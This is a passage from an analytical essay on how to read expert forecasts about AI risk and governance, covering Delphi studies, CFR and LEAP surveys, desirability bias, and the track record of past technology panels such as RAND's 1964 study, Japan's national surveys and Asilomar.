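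The comparison is persuasive up to a point. Few people would accept a one-in-eight chance of a million deaths within five years, whatever its source. But many of the outcomes that the study rates as catastrophic would not kill anyone, and a society might tolerate a higher chance of a $100 billion loss from a technology it expects to earn far more. Engineers can also study past dam failures, while Saeri and colleagues point out that there is no comparable record for dangerous capabilities or for AI that pursues its own goals, so a rule written for measured risks has to rely on averages of opinion.

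The choice of 10 per cent also matters, because under pragmatic mitigations none of the 24 risks would exceed a limit of 13 per cent and all of them would exceed a limit just under 5 per cent. In the results, Saeri and colleagues call 10 per cent a "descriptive reference level" and say it is not an objective threshold, but in the discussion they treat it as the point beyond which a risk is intolerable.

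Even a reader who accepts the premise needs evidence that rules would work at an acceptable cost. The study's two scenarios supply rough equivalents of p0 and p1 in the licence formula, the chances of disaster without and with action. For dangerous capabilities, these are 21.5 and 12 per cent. But p1 describes an unspecified set of efforts by organisations and governments, some of which could be voluntary. The cost, C, is missing, and the panel could not have judged it because panellists had to assume that the efforts were cost-effective. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask which mitigations would work, which governments should adopt or what side effects they might have. They still conclude that experts judged "sensible regulations" could reduce the worst risks, although the scenario never mentioned regulations.

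The website also attributes the conclusion to the panel, with the words "experts point to three implications", one of which is that voluntary action needs rules and enforcement. The questionnaire had no question about this. The attribution is partly justified, because many of the panellists are among the paper's 188 named authors and presumably accepted its text. But that makes the conclusion more like a signed statement than a Delphi result, because it was not put to an anonymous vote and the panellists who chose not to sign may not agree with it.

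None of this makes the recommendation wrong. The argument about competition between developers is serious, and it resembles what lab employees and others told Schuett and colleagues' workshop in 2023. But it also gives a reason to doubt that governments will follow the advice. Saeri and colleagues warn that competitive pressure tempts developers to lobby for weaker regulation. If they are right, competition could weaken both of the groups with the most responsibility and make enforceable rules less likely even as it makes them necessary.

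### When the percentage counts people

The Delphi paper gives two almost identical figures for dangerous capabilities. Panellists who rated this risk gave it, on average, a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. Separately, 21.6 per cent of the experts named it among the three risks that concerned them most. That share is fairly high, since each risk would have received 12.5 per cent if everyone had picked three at random, but it does not measure how likely a catastrophe is.

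The share of experts who agree is easier to mistake for a probability when it is large. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy organisation, surveyed experts about AI and world politics in 2035. Brandt and Segal reported in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80 per cent of respondents "expect that AI governance will be fragmented". A reader could easily misread this as an 80 per cent chance of fragmentation.

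The percentage of experts who expect an outcome can differ greatly from the probability they give it. Suppose 80 of 100 experts each think fragmentation has a 60 per cent chance, and the other 20 think it has a 30 per cent chance. Eighty per cent of them expect fragmentation, but their average probability is 54 per cent. If all 100 thought the chance was 51 per cent, a survey could report unanimous agreement that fragmentation will happen, even though every expert considered it barely more likely than not.

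In its questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR asked respondents how coherent or fragmented they expected international AI governance to be by 2035. They answered on a slider from 0 to 100, which did not represent a probability. At one end, all major countries would follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms. At the other, each major country would run its own competing framework.

The "more than 80 per cent" are the respondents who placed the slider nearer the fragmented end. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* presents the scale so that higher scores mean more coherence. It reports a median of 29 and a mean of 32, with 52 per cent of respondents scoring below 30. These scores measure how fragmented respondents expect governance to be, not how sure they are. A person who is certain that most countries will share some rules without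 enforcing them might choose 45 and be counted among those who expect fragmentation.

Most respondents did expect something closer to competing national systems than to common rules, and the median of 29 is well below the midpoint. But the coherent end of the scale requires every major country to follow enforced rules, so an expert could expect real progress and still score well under 50. CFR also asked respondents how confident they were in their estimates, and Brandt and Segal report "a high degree of epistemic humility", which the headline figure leaves out.

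Another CFR question comes much closer to a forecast. It asked how likely it was that by 2035 a multilateral treaty would be in force that placed binding obligations on the development or use of the most advanced AI and included verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting. The questionnaire gave the international system of nuclear safeguards as a comparison. The question is far more precise than the slider because it has a date and something close to a resolution criterion, so events could largely settle it. The answers would still be hard to score, since respondents chose from five grades between "very unlikely" and "very likely". Brandt and Segal's list of takeaways does not include this question.

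**Conditional questions.** Some of the other headline findings leave out the conditions in the survey questions. Brandt and Segal wrote that more than 70 per cent of respondents considered a serious AI accident "the most likely trigger for change". The questionnaire listed seven events, including an accident, a US–China conflict and large protests, and asked how much each would shift the respondent's estimates if it happened within three years. More than 70 per cent thought an accident would make governance more coherent, but they weren't asked how likely an accident was or which event was the most likely trigger. More than 70 per cent also thought a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, which is unsurprising, since a treaty is a form of coherent governance.

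A plurality of respondents chose a US–China agreement as the most likely force behind a binding multilateral framework. The question began "If a binding multilateral AI governance framework emerges by 2035", so respondents could choose that answer whether they thought the chance of any framework was 2 per cent or 90 per cent.

The takeaways also present a prediction as a fact about the present. The heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing" introduces the finding that only 5 per cent of respondents expect domestic institutions to keep pace with AI, but respondents were predicting how well institutions would have kept pace by 2035. They could also answer "neither lagging nor keeping pace", so the other 95 per cent did not all predict failure.

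The percentage of experts who agree with a statement applies only to the people who replied, and a different sample can reverse it. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) recruited respondents by email from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. It received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Among those who described themselves, 84 per cent were based in North America and 41 per cent were 65 or older. Only 39 per cent rated their familiarity with AI's technical development at 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 73 per cent for international relations. Brandt and Segal say the sample is not representative.

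Answers to one question varied widely by age. Overall, 46 per cent of respondents expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to remain concentrated in a few hands, and 54 per cent expected it to spread. The share expecting concentration was 61 per cent among those aged 35 to 49, 53 per cent among those aged 50 to 64 and 32 per cent among those aged 65 and over. Leaving out the oldest group would raise the overall share to about 57 per cent, a majority, without anyone changing their answer.

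### Forecasts of what other experts will say

Experts can also give percentages about other experts' opinions. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP results reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of "slow" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI would outperform any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks.

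*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that LEAP had asked panellists to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in December 2030, so the 23 per cent was a forecast of a future vote.

Two experts can give the same answer to that question while holding very different beliefs. Suppose one is certain that progress will fall between LEAP's moderate and rapid scenarios and that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid". She answers 23 per cent, although she gives no chance to a majority for "rapid". The other thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that progress will be so fast that everyone votes "rapid", and a 77 per cent chance that nobody will. His average expected vote is also 23 per cent, which matches his probability of a "rapid" result because he expects either everyone or nobody to choose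 it. Readers could not tell from the published figure which belief an expert held.

Panellists were to vote for whichever scenario matched the world most closely, so even a unanimous vote for "rapid" would not mean that everything in that scenario had happened. A world in which AI beat every software engineer but discovered no cures might still be closer to "rapid" than to any other scenario.

The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23 per cent of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. In a later wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), respondents gave timelines to a rapid-progress scenario, which are closer to what most readers of the original figure wanted to know.

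Asking the panellists to forecast a vote was reasonable, because no official statistic will record whether AI progress was "rapid", while a vote in 2030 will produce a number that the organisers can score each forecast against. The mistake was to report the answers as though the panellists had been asked to forecast AI progress itself.

The same device could make some of the vague statements about AI governance testable. Organisers could name a jury now and ask forecasters what share of it will call global AI governance "robust" at the end of 2030. Ojanen and colleagues' statement would then have a resolution criterion, without anyone having to define "robust" in advance. But the result would have to be reported as a forecast of the jury's opinion, because a forecaster who expected a strict jury would give a low figure even if she thought the new institutions would be strong.

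## Whether experts' wishes colour their forecasts

Careful reading can stop someone from mistaking a recommendation for a forecast, but it doesn't help when the expert's wishes have shifted the forecast. Suppose that, on the evidence alone, an expert would give a licensing law a 30 per cent chance of passing. She has campaigned for the law for years and writes down 40. A reader who correctly quotes her answer as a forecast still gets a figure that is ten points too high.

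This is desirability bias, which can also make a feared outcome seem less likely. It need not involve dishonesty, since the campaigner may sincerely believe her 40 per cent forecast.

### Six Delphi studies and a way to measure the bias

*Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analyses six Delphi studies. Panellists gave higher probabilities to projections they considered desirable than to neutral ones, and lower probabilities to those they considered undesirable. The bias shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear.

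Ecken and colleagues also proposed a procedure for measuring the bias after a study ends. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021) describes it as adjusting the probability answers based on the experts' desirability ratings. In a simplified example, five experts assess the statement that most large economies will require outside audits of advanced AI by 2030, and rate its desirability from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral.

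| Expert | Desirability | Probability | Adjustment | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 70% | −20 | 50% |
| B | 5 | 50% | −20 | 30% |
| C | 4 | 50% | −10 | 40% |
| D | 3 | 45% | 0 | 45% |
| E | 3 | 35% | 0 | 35% |
| Average | 4 | 50% | −10 | 40% |

1. The analyst gives each expert's answer to each statement its own row.
2. She fits a straight line to see how probability changes with desirability. Here it rises by 10 points per grade, because the experts who answered 3, 4 and 5 gave average probabilities of 40, 50 and 60 per cent.
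3. She subtracts 10 points for every grade above neutral, and would add 10 for every grade below it.
4. She compares the averages. The panel said 50 per cent, the adjusted figure is 40, and the difference of 10 points is the estimated bias.

A real analysis would pool many statements. Beiderbeck and colleagues applied the procedure to a Delphi of 110 experts on how COVID-19 would affect European football. They found it laborious and recommended simpler techniques, such as correlating the two ratings.

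The adjusted figure estimates what an indifferent expert would forecast, so it is unreliable when hardly anyone is indifferent. On the Demos Helsinki panel, for example, nearly everyone wanted robust global AI governance. Ecken and colleagues warn that decisions may suffer most when experts share a strong wish. In those cases, the ratings also vary too little for the wish's effect to be measured.

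### The Horizon Europe Delphi

Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues (2022), in *Probability and desirability of future developments*, looked for the same bias in a large online Delphi that helped the EU prepare Horizon Europe, its research funding programme. The survey had 147 statements on science, technology and research policy. Participants chose fields they knew about and worked through the statements in them. For each one, they picked a date from a list that ran from 2025 to "after 2040" and "never", then justified it by ticking arguments already on the screen or adding their own. They could see how many people had ticked each argument, and could return later to see the group's dates and revise their own.

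Cuhls and colleagues used these arguments to test whether experts' wishes affected their forecasts. If wishes led experts to predict earlier dates, the statements with the most votes for arguments about desirability should have had earlier dates. They found no consistent link, a result they called "surprising, but encouraging". Arguments about feasibility did correlate with the expected date.

The difference in measures may explain much of the contrast with the six earlier studies. Voting for an argument is only weak evidence of what a participant wished for. Someone who wanted a cure but thought money would decide the date might have ticked only the argument about money. Cuhls and colleagues also compared averages across statements, which can miss a bias within each statement. Suppose that for every statement, half the participants are enthusiasts who say 2030 and half are sceptics who say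 2040. Every statement then averages 2035, so the averages show no link with desirability even though each person's date follows their wishes.

The statements may also have differed too little in desirability for a link to show, since most people want to defeat infectious diseases and build a low-carbon economy, two of the themes that came out of the exercise. The format may have reduced the bias too, because participants saw other people's arguments before giving their first date, whereas in an ordinary Delphi they would see them only in the second round. Beiderbeck and colleagues gave their football panel two arguments for and two against each statement to reduce this bias. Running both analyses on the same set of answers would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

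### Why a correlation does not prove bias

Wishes and forecasts can go together even if nobody is biased, because experts may want what is feasible. Suppose a panel rates outside audits as desirable because they look workable, and gives them a 60 per cent chance. It rates a worldwide halt to AI research as undesirable because it looks unworkable, and gives it 5 per cent. No wish has affected either forecast, so applying the correction would lower the 60, raise the 5 and make both forecasts worse. The 2020 panel on AI ethics gave regulatory measures low ratings on every scale, which could likewise reflect either bias or honest doubts about regulation.

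Experts may also know that what they want tends to get done, sometimes because they will do it themselves. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2023 survey and later helped draft the European code of practice, had good reason to expect Europe to adopt some of the practices. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed research on the bias and left out studies in which people had real control over the outcome. They point out that a runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so she is right to expect a better result.

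In the 1932 US presidential election, 93 per cent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73 per cent of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl regard this link between preference and prediction as well established in politics and sport, and researchers have also found it among professional investment managers. But Krizan and Windschitl argue that only an experiment can show that the preference caused the prediction. Expectations can also shape wishes, as when voters warm to the candidate they think will win, or the same knowledge can shape both.

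Researchers can test whether wishes colour forecasts by changing what people want while keeping the evidence the same. In a 1951 study by Marks, children drew cards from packs after learning what share of the cards were pictures. Drawing a picture won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. Undergraduates showed a much weaker effect, expecting the marked card 61 per cent of the time when it won points and 48 per cent when it lost them.

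Krizan and Windschitl combined the experiments that reported enough data.

| Type of answer | Samples | People | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no prediction in a game of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| Probability or confidence in a game of chance | 9 | 286 | Almost none (0.01 standard deviations) |
| Probability of a more realistic event, such as a team winning at darts | 5 | 409 | Small increase (0.20 standard deviations) |

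If people predicted an unwanted outcome half the time, odds 2.26 times as high would mean they predicted a wanted one about 69 per cent of the time. The effect on realistic events is much smaller, at 0.20 standard deviations, which is 4 percentage points in a panel whose probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points.

Delphi panels on AI governance mostly ask about the likelihood of realistic events, so the last row is the best guide, though a rough one. In two darts experiments, the researcher split participants into arbitrary teams, and people rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 points higher than their opponents did. In Krizan and Windschitl's own experiment, a trivia contest, participants showed no overall bias, because they were too optimistic about their teammates on easy subjects, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic on hard ones, such as baroque music.

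None of these realistic experiments asked experts about laws or treaties, where the effect could be larger. The effect on card probabilities may be tiny because people can work out the answer from the pack, which nobody can do for a treaty on AI. Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people guard against wishful thinking when they expect events to prove them right or wrong. Rewarding accuracy or telling people to be accurate made no significant difference in the card experiments, but there were few studies to compare. If the suggestion is right, experts are more prone to wishful thinking when they assess vague statements such as "robust global AI governance" than when they answer a question with a resolution criterion.

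Researchers can't randomly decide which experts want an AI treaty, but they could give a random half of a panel an extra reason to want a particular law, such as a promised donation to each person's chosen charity if a distant country passes it by a set date. If everyone read the same briefing and the half with the donation gave higher probabilities, the promise must have caused the difference. The experiment would probably understate the effect of convictions built up over a career. Researchers could also ask supporters and opponents of many laws to forecast whether each will pass, then compare the forecasts with the results. If supporters' forecasts were regularly too high and opponents' too low, bias would be a likely explanation, provided the two groups had similar information.

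### Pressure between rounds

Ecken and colleagues found that the bias shrinks between rounds, but panellists' responses to feedback can also be biased. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, discuss the bandwagon effect, which leads panellists to move towards the group's view because the group holds it, and belief perseverance, which leads them to keep their original view despite good reasons to change it.

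The bandwagon effect could make desirability bias seem to shrink without improving the forecast. Suppose a supporter of a law gives it a 70 per cent chance and an opponent gives it 30. After seeing the average of 50, they move to 55 and 45. The gap between them has fallen from 40 points to 10, but the group's forecast is still 50. If a panel has three supporters who say 60, 65 and 70, they may all settle on 65, and any overestimate they share will remain.

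Feedback seems to help on the whole. According to *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, a review of experiments, Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of individual answers in 12 studies, worse in two and tied in two. That is a better record than in RAND's "Twenty Questions" experiment. The review's caveat is that laboratory Delphis differ from the original method in features such as the panellists' expertise and the kind of feedback they receive.

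Wright and Rowe conclude in *Group-based judgmental forecasting* that changing one's mind after a group exchange is most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied and minority views are protected. A panel on AI risk recruited largely from one professional network would lack that variety, even if its members answered anonymously.

Organisers can take some precautions. Beiderbeck and colleagues warned their panel about common biases, provided separate boxes for comments for and against each statement, and showed participants only the group's mean answer because they thought further statistics might trigger more bias. But the mean alone is enough to cause a bandwagon effect, since it shows everyone where the group stands.

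### Overstating a danger to prompt action

An expert may also give a false figure on purpose. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe might write 25 because ministers are more likely to act on 25. Gordon and Helmer worried about this kind of manipulation in 1964. It raises forecasts of unwanted outcomes, whereas desirability bias lowers them, so the two can cancel out. If the evidence supports 20 per cent, an expert's dread might lead her to believe 15, and she might then write 20 to alarm ministers. A study may therefore find no link between wishes and forecasts even when both effects are present.

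Participants in the Horizon Europe Delphi may have had a different motive: attracting research funding. The European Commission's *Transitions on the Horizon* (2018) described the survey data as "very helpful" for its thinking about research policy, so a scientist might have forecast a breakthrough in her field earlier than she expected it. The lack of a consistent link between desirability and early dates is weak evidence that few participants did this.

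People who want AI regulated have a reason to exaggerate its risks, and people whose employers would bear the cost have a reason to play them down. Panellists in the 272-expert Delphi estimated the chance of catastrophe with and without extra measures, so one who wanted action could have overstated the risk without the measures and understated it with them. Anonymity protects panellists from pressure, but it also means they face no penalty for exaggerating, and nobody scores their answers for accuracy.

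No published study seems to have measured how often AI experts' wishes colour their forecasts. Pessimistic ratings are not evidence that they do. In *Drugs foresight 2020*, a Delphi on drug policy, the panel thought new synthetic drugs would probably become much more common, which it did not want. It strongly wanted faster legislation to greatly reduce designer drugs, but thought this unlikely. The experts may have been sounding an alarm or simply reporting a difficult situation. Mangelkramer (2024), in *Options for making responsive future strategy to foster sustainability transitions*, treated such a gap between desirability and probability as real and asked 21 experts on German farming and food how to close it.

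Organisers could test directly whether experts' wishes colour their forecasts by telling a random half of a panel that their answers will be scored and the other half that their answers will go into a briefing for ministers. If the second half gave higher probabilities of disaster, exaggeration would be a plausible explanation.

### Evidence on AI experts

The closest evidence on AI experts comes from *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 119 academics with experience of AI, most of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, on how likely each was within ten years and how positive it would be if it happened. Brauner and colleagues ran a single round and did not test for desirability bias.

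Experts who viewed the scenarios more positively also tended to think them more likely (a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Across the 71 scenarios, the ones experts liked more also tended to be the ones they thought more likely (0.27). For the public, the correlations were 0.04 and 0.05.

Mild bias among experts would produce figures like these, but there are other possible explanations. Academics who work on AI may choose to develop what they think is valuable, and so have good reason to expect it. Some of the link across people may also come from which scenarios each person happened to receive, since anyone given several that were both pleasant and likely would have high averages on both scales.

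Wishful thinking doesn't explain all of the experts' forecasts. Of the 71 scenarios, they rated "AI is misused by criminals" both the most likely and the most negative. They were also more sceptical than the public that humans would lose control of AI. Both groups disliked that idea about equally, so a difference in wishes can hardly explain the difference in forecasts.

For AI governance itself, the Demos Helsinki panel's average ratings allow a crude check. The bias would produce a positive correlation between desirability and probability, but across the panel's eight statements the correlation is about −0.4. Removing just one statement, that AI will develop too fast for governments, changes it to about +0.6. A better test would compare each panellist's desirability ratings with their own probability ratings, as Ecken and colleagues' procedure does, but with only 22 respondents the result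 would still be rough.

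## How earlier technology panels fared

Some technology panels are now old enough that their forecasts can be checked against events. A panel's ratings can hint at bias, but only this check can show how good its forecasts were. Forecasts and recommendations need to be judged separately. A forecast succeeds if the event happens as described and roughly when the panel predicted. A recommendation can fail because nobody adopts it, or because people adopt it and it does not have the effect its supporters expected.

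### RAND's forecasts of 1964

Theodore Gordon, who ran the 1964 RAND study with Olaf Helmer, later published a tally of its results in *The Delphi Method*, a chapter written for the Millennium Project, an international network for research on the future. He lists thirteen forecasts that were "on target" and five "big misses". The hits include oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automated translation. The misses are fusion power, limited weather control, general immunisation against disease, a crewed landing on Mars, and a world population below six billion in 2000.

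Gordon calls this a cursory review, and he was assessing his own work. His list also leaves out the panel's median dates, which make the record look worse.

| Forecast | Panel's median year | What happened | Gordon's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral contraceptives, or another simple and cheap way to control fertility | 1970 | US regulators approved the first pill in 1960 | Hit |
| New organs by transplant or artificial replacement | 1972 | Surgeons transplanted a kidney in 1954 and a heart in 1967 | Hit |
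| Automated translation | 1972 | Google launched its free service in 2006 | Hit |
| Fusion power | 1985 | No fusion plant supplies a grid | Miss |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | Nobody can do it reliably | Miss |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | No such vaccine exists | Miss |

American women were already taking the pill when the panel answered, so that forecast needed little foresight. By this reckoning, automated translation arrived more than thirty years later than the panel expected, so a government that had stopped training translators in 1964 would have regretted it.

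A panel can be good at forecasting even if one event happens later than its median year. If a median year marks an even chance, about half of the events should happen after it or never. Two of the six events in the table happened on time. If each had an independent even chance, two or fewer would happen on time about 34 per cent of the time, so this small, hand-picked sample is weak evidence either way. A proper test would score every item in the study by a rule fixed in advance.

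The technical forecasts seem to have done better than the social ones, though Gordon's tally contains only one mainly social item, world population. The panel's guess for 2000 was about a billion too low. The panel also expected only 8 billion people in 2100, a figure the world had almost reached eighty years early, as Bauman pointed out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's own look back at the study.

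The Mars forecast depended partly on politics. After the Moon landings, the US government chose not to pay for a crewed Mars mission. Gordon uses a Mars landing as his teaching example of a Delphi question, and he imagines a panellist giving a late date because robots could do the work, leaving little reason to spend money on sending people. He also notes that likelihood questions may need experts who know the frontiers of research, while policy questions may need people who understand what is politically possible. Forecasting a Mars landing or an AI treaty takes both kinds of expertise.

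Other social claims were too vague to score. Gordon and Helmer suggested that automation might leave most people with nothing economically useful to do, so that earning a living might become a privilege instead of a necessity. American payrolls grew from about 58 million jobs in 1964 to about 159 million in 2024, but this growth doesn't refute their claim, which was only about what might happen.

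Feedback between rounds did not remove every odd idea. One panellist predicted that armies would control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground, and Gordon and Helmer wrote that they were surprised the others had not rejected this outright.

Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes an exercise in which researchers later asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their predictions. The forecasts looked over-optimistic in hindsight, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

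### Japan's repeated surveys

Japan has a much larger record. Since 1971 its government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years, asking specialists when they expect particular developments to happen over the next thirty years or so. The first five surveys covered 4,320 developments in total. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute of the science ministry, took over with the fifth survey and later asked expert panels to check which of the developments had happened.

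*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that around 70 per cent of the foresight topics assessed had been realized. This figure includes topics that the assessors called "partially realized", either because only some of what they described had happened or because they had come true from some viewpoints but not all.

A later assessment covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, including 147 that earlier assessors had marked as unrealised. It also found that about 70 per cent had come true at least in part. According to the Institute for Future Technology's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), which describes this work, a topic could count as partly realised in three ways:

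- it had several elements, and some of them had happened;
- its definition was unclear, but it had happened to some degree;
- it had happened in part, though not in full.

The second rule gives vague topics an advantage, since a poorly defined forecast can get credit that a precise one would not.

The headline figure depends heavily on these partial successes. The Institute for Future Technology's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) shows the status of each survey's topics about twenty years later.

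| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fifth survey's success rate is 68 per cent if partial successes count in full and 10 per cent if they do not count at all. If each partial success counts as half, the rate is 39 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the first survey.

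The questions changed between surveys, so the decline does not show that Japanese experts became worse forecasters. Nearly a quarter of the topics in the first survey were short-term, compared with fewer than 2 per cent in the fifth. Questions about whether people would widely use a technology also became more common, and the answers depend on social conditions as well as engineering. The institute found these topics difficult to assess, and assessors often rated them "partly realised". Many questions about AI governance are of this kind. If a panel had predicted in 2023 that outside audits of advanced AI would become normal practice, an assessor in 2026 would probably call the forecast partly realised.

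These rates don't measure whether events happened on time. NISTEP did not compare forecast years with actual years, because the year of an achievement is sometimes hard to determine. A topic could therefore be achieved decades late and still count as a success. Preventing cancer metastasis, the spread of a tumour to other parts of the body, is an example of how far dates can slip.

| Survey | Forecast year for preventing metastasis |
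|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 |
| 2009–10 | 2023 for a working drug, 2032 for general use |

Some surveys have two dates because separate panels on medicine and life science answered the same question. In every survey, the panels expected the goal to be reached in 13 to 23 years.

Experts also missed breakthroughs that were about to happen. In the sixth survey, they forecast that scientists would clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015. Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, soon after the experts filled in the questionnaire. Yokoo attributes such errors partly to the use of the median, which can hide a minority who see a breakthrough coming.

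Assessors also had to decide how literally to read each topic. They marked electronic newspapers delivered by satellite or terrestrial broadcast as unrealised for lack of demand, although by then millions of people were reading newspapers on the internet. But at the end of 2009 they judged that AI that mimics the brain's thought process, forecast for 2017, was already partly realised. NISTEP listed it as one of thirteen topics that arrived more than five years early, though the assessors had marked all thirteen as only partly realised.

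Technical difficulty was the most common reason forecasts failed, but some failed because of cost, politics or public attitudes. The 1992 panel expected Japan to have standards by 2006 for releasing useful genetically modified organisms into the open environment. It also expected a practical way of disposing of solidified high-level nuclear waste by 2009. Assessors attributed both failures to social problems. These two forecasts resemble forecasts about AI governance more closely than those about solar cells or cloned sheep do.

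A realisation rate also doesn't account for developments that nobody asked about. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched all the surveys for topics that mention AI by name and found 14 in 1992, one in 2005, none in 2010 and 44 in 2025. Some topics probably described similar technology in other words. But the 2010 survey came just before deep learning transformed the field, and it could have had a perfect realisation rate without giving any warning of that change.

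Consistent with this record, Yokoo and Okuwada (2012) concluded in *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan* that the surveys are useful for suggesting the direction of technological development in the distant future, although their effectiveness varies with the kind of topic.

Some of the weaknesses of such exercises may come from their scale. In 2022, Belton, Cuhls and Wright reviewed 42 large technology surveys of this type, which averaged about 2,000 participants and had up to about 450 questions. They found that organisers seldom asked participants for their reasons and often summarised the numerical answers poorly. The reviewers suspected that organisers were under political pressure to show that many experts had taken part.

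### Sackman's critique and the experimental reply

Harold Sackman doubted that Delphi forecasts deserved any special trust in a 1974 report for RAND, long before NISTEP published its results. Much of the report was about how such forecasts were made. Sackman cited considerable evidence that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. He also argued that vague questions produced ambiguous results, that panellists gave snap judgements on complex matters, and that the apparent consensus came from group suggestion.

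His strongest argument was that the accuracy of Delphi forecasts is suspect unless researchers compare the answers with independent facts. He recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its principles.

Sackman acknowledged that he had examined about 150 of several hundred studies, and he described the claim that most Delphi results are unreliable as suggested but not proven. He also did not compare Delphi with other methods, such as simulation or extrapolating trends. A planner who needs an estimate has to use some method, and an imperfect panel may still be better than a committee or a single adviser.

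In their 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted how often Delphi groups did better than the alternatives in experiments.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups, in which people answer alone and researchers combine their answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary groups, in which people meet and discuss | 5 | 1 | 2 |

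Leaving out ties, Delphi won 12 of 14 comparisons with statistical groups, which simply combine separate answers, and five of six with ordinary groups, which hold a meeting. If the methods were equally good and the studies independent, Delphi would do at least this well about 0.6 per cent of the time against statistical groups and about 11 per cent of the time against ordinary groups. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that Delphi improves on combining separate answers, but only suggestive that it improves on a meeting. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it beats other structured ways of running a group. They thought a well-designed Delphi might do better than the laboratory versions.

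Some of this research does use the independent facts that Sackman asked for. In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) asked eight groups of about twenty students and graduates questions about the near future. The researchers got satisfactory answers to 32 of 40 questions, and Delphi was at least as effective on these as on almanac questions.

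But a short-range prediction is much easier to check than a forecast for 2035, and probably easier to make. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only the method and the length of time significantly affected accuracy. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Rowe and Wright's review is a good reason to prefer a Delphi to an unstructured meeting, but it does not show that either can predict AI law ten years ahead.

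### Asilomar

The best-known success for expert recommendations began in the early 1970s, when biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint a committee and consider guidelines. As far as anyone knows, laboratories did put off the experiments.

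In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They recommended that most recombinant DNA research resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk, and that scientists continue to hold off on a few of the most dangerous experiments. The NIH committee met the day after the conference ended. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that also matched precautions to risk, and institutions that broke them could lose their grants.

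Asilomar succeeded in getting its advice adopted, but whether the advice prevented any harm is harder to know. No epidemic followed, but later experiments suggested that the risk was much smaller than many had feared, and the NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978. Scientists then did a great deal of work under the looser rules without the disasters people had imagined. In the licence formula, the difference between p0 and p1 was probably small. The advice may still have been wise in 1975, before anyone had this evidence.

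### The European expert group

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from universities, industry and civil society to its High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The guidelines were voluntary, but the Commission drew on them when it prepared the AI Act. The Act's preamble lists all seven requirements, though its binding articles cover some more fully than others.

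| Requirement in 2019 | Main trace in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | High-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure |
| Privacy and data governance | Rules on the quality of training data, with privacy left mostly to existing data protection law |
| Transparency | Documentation and instructions for high-risk systems, and disclosure of some AI-generated content |
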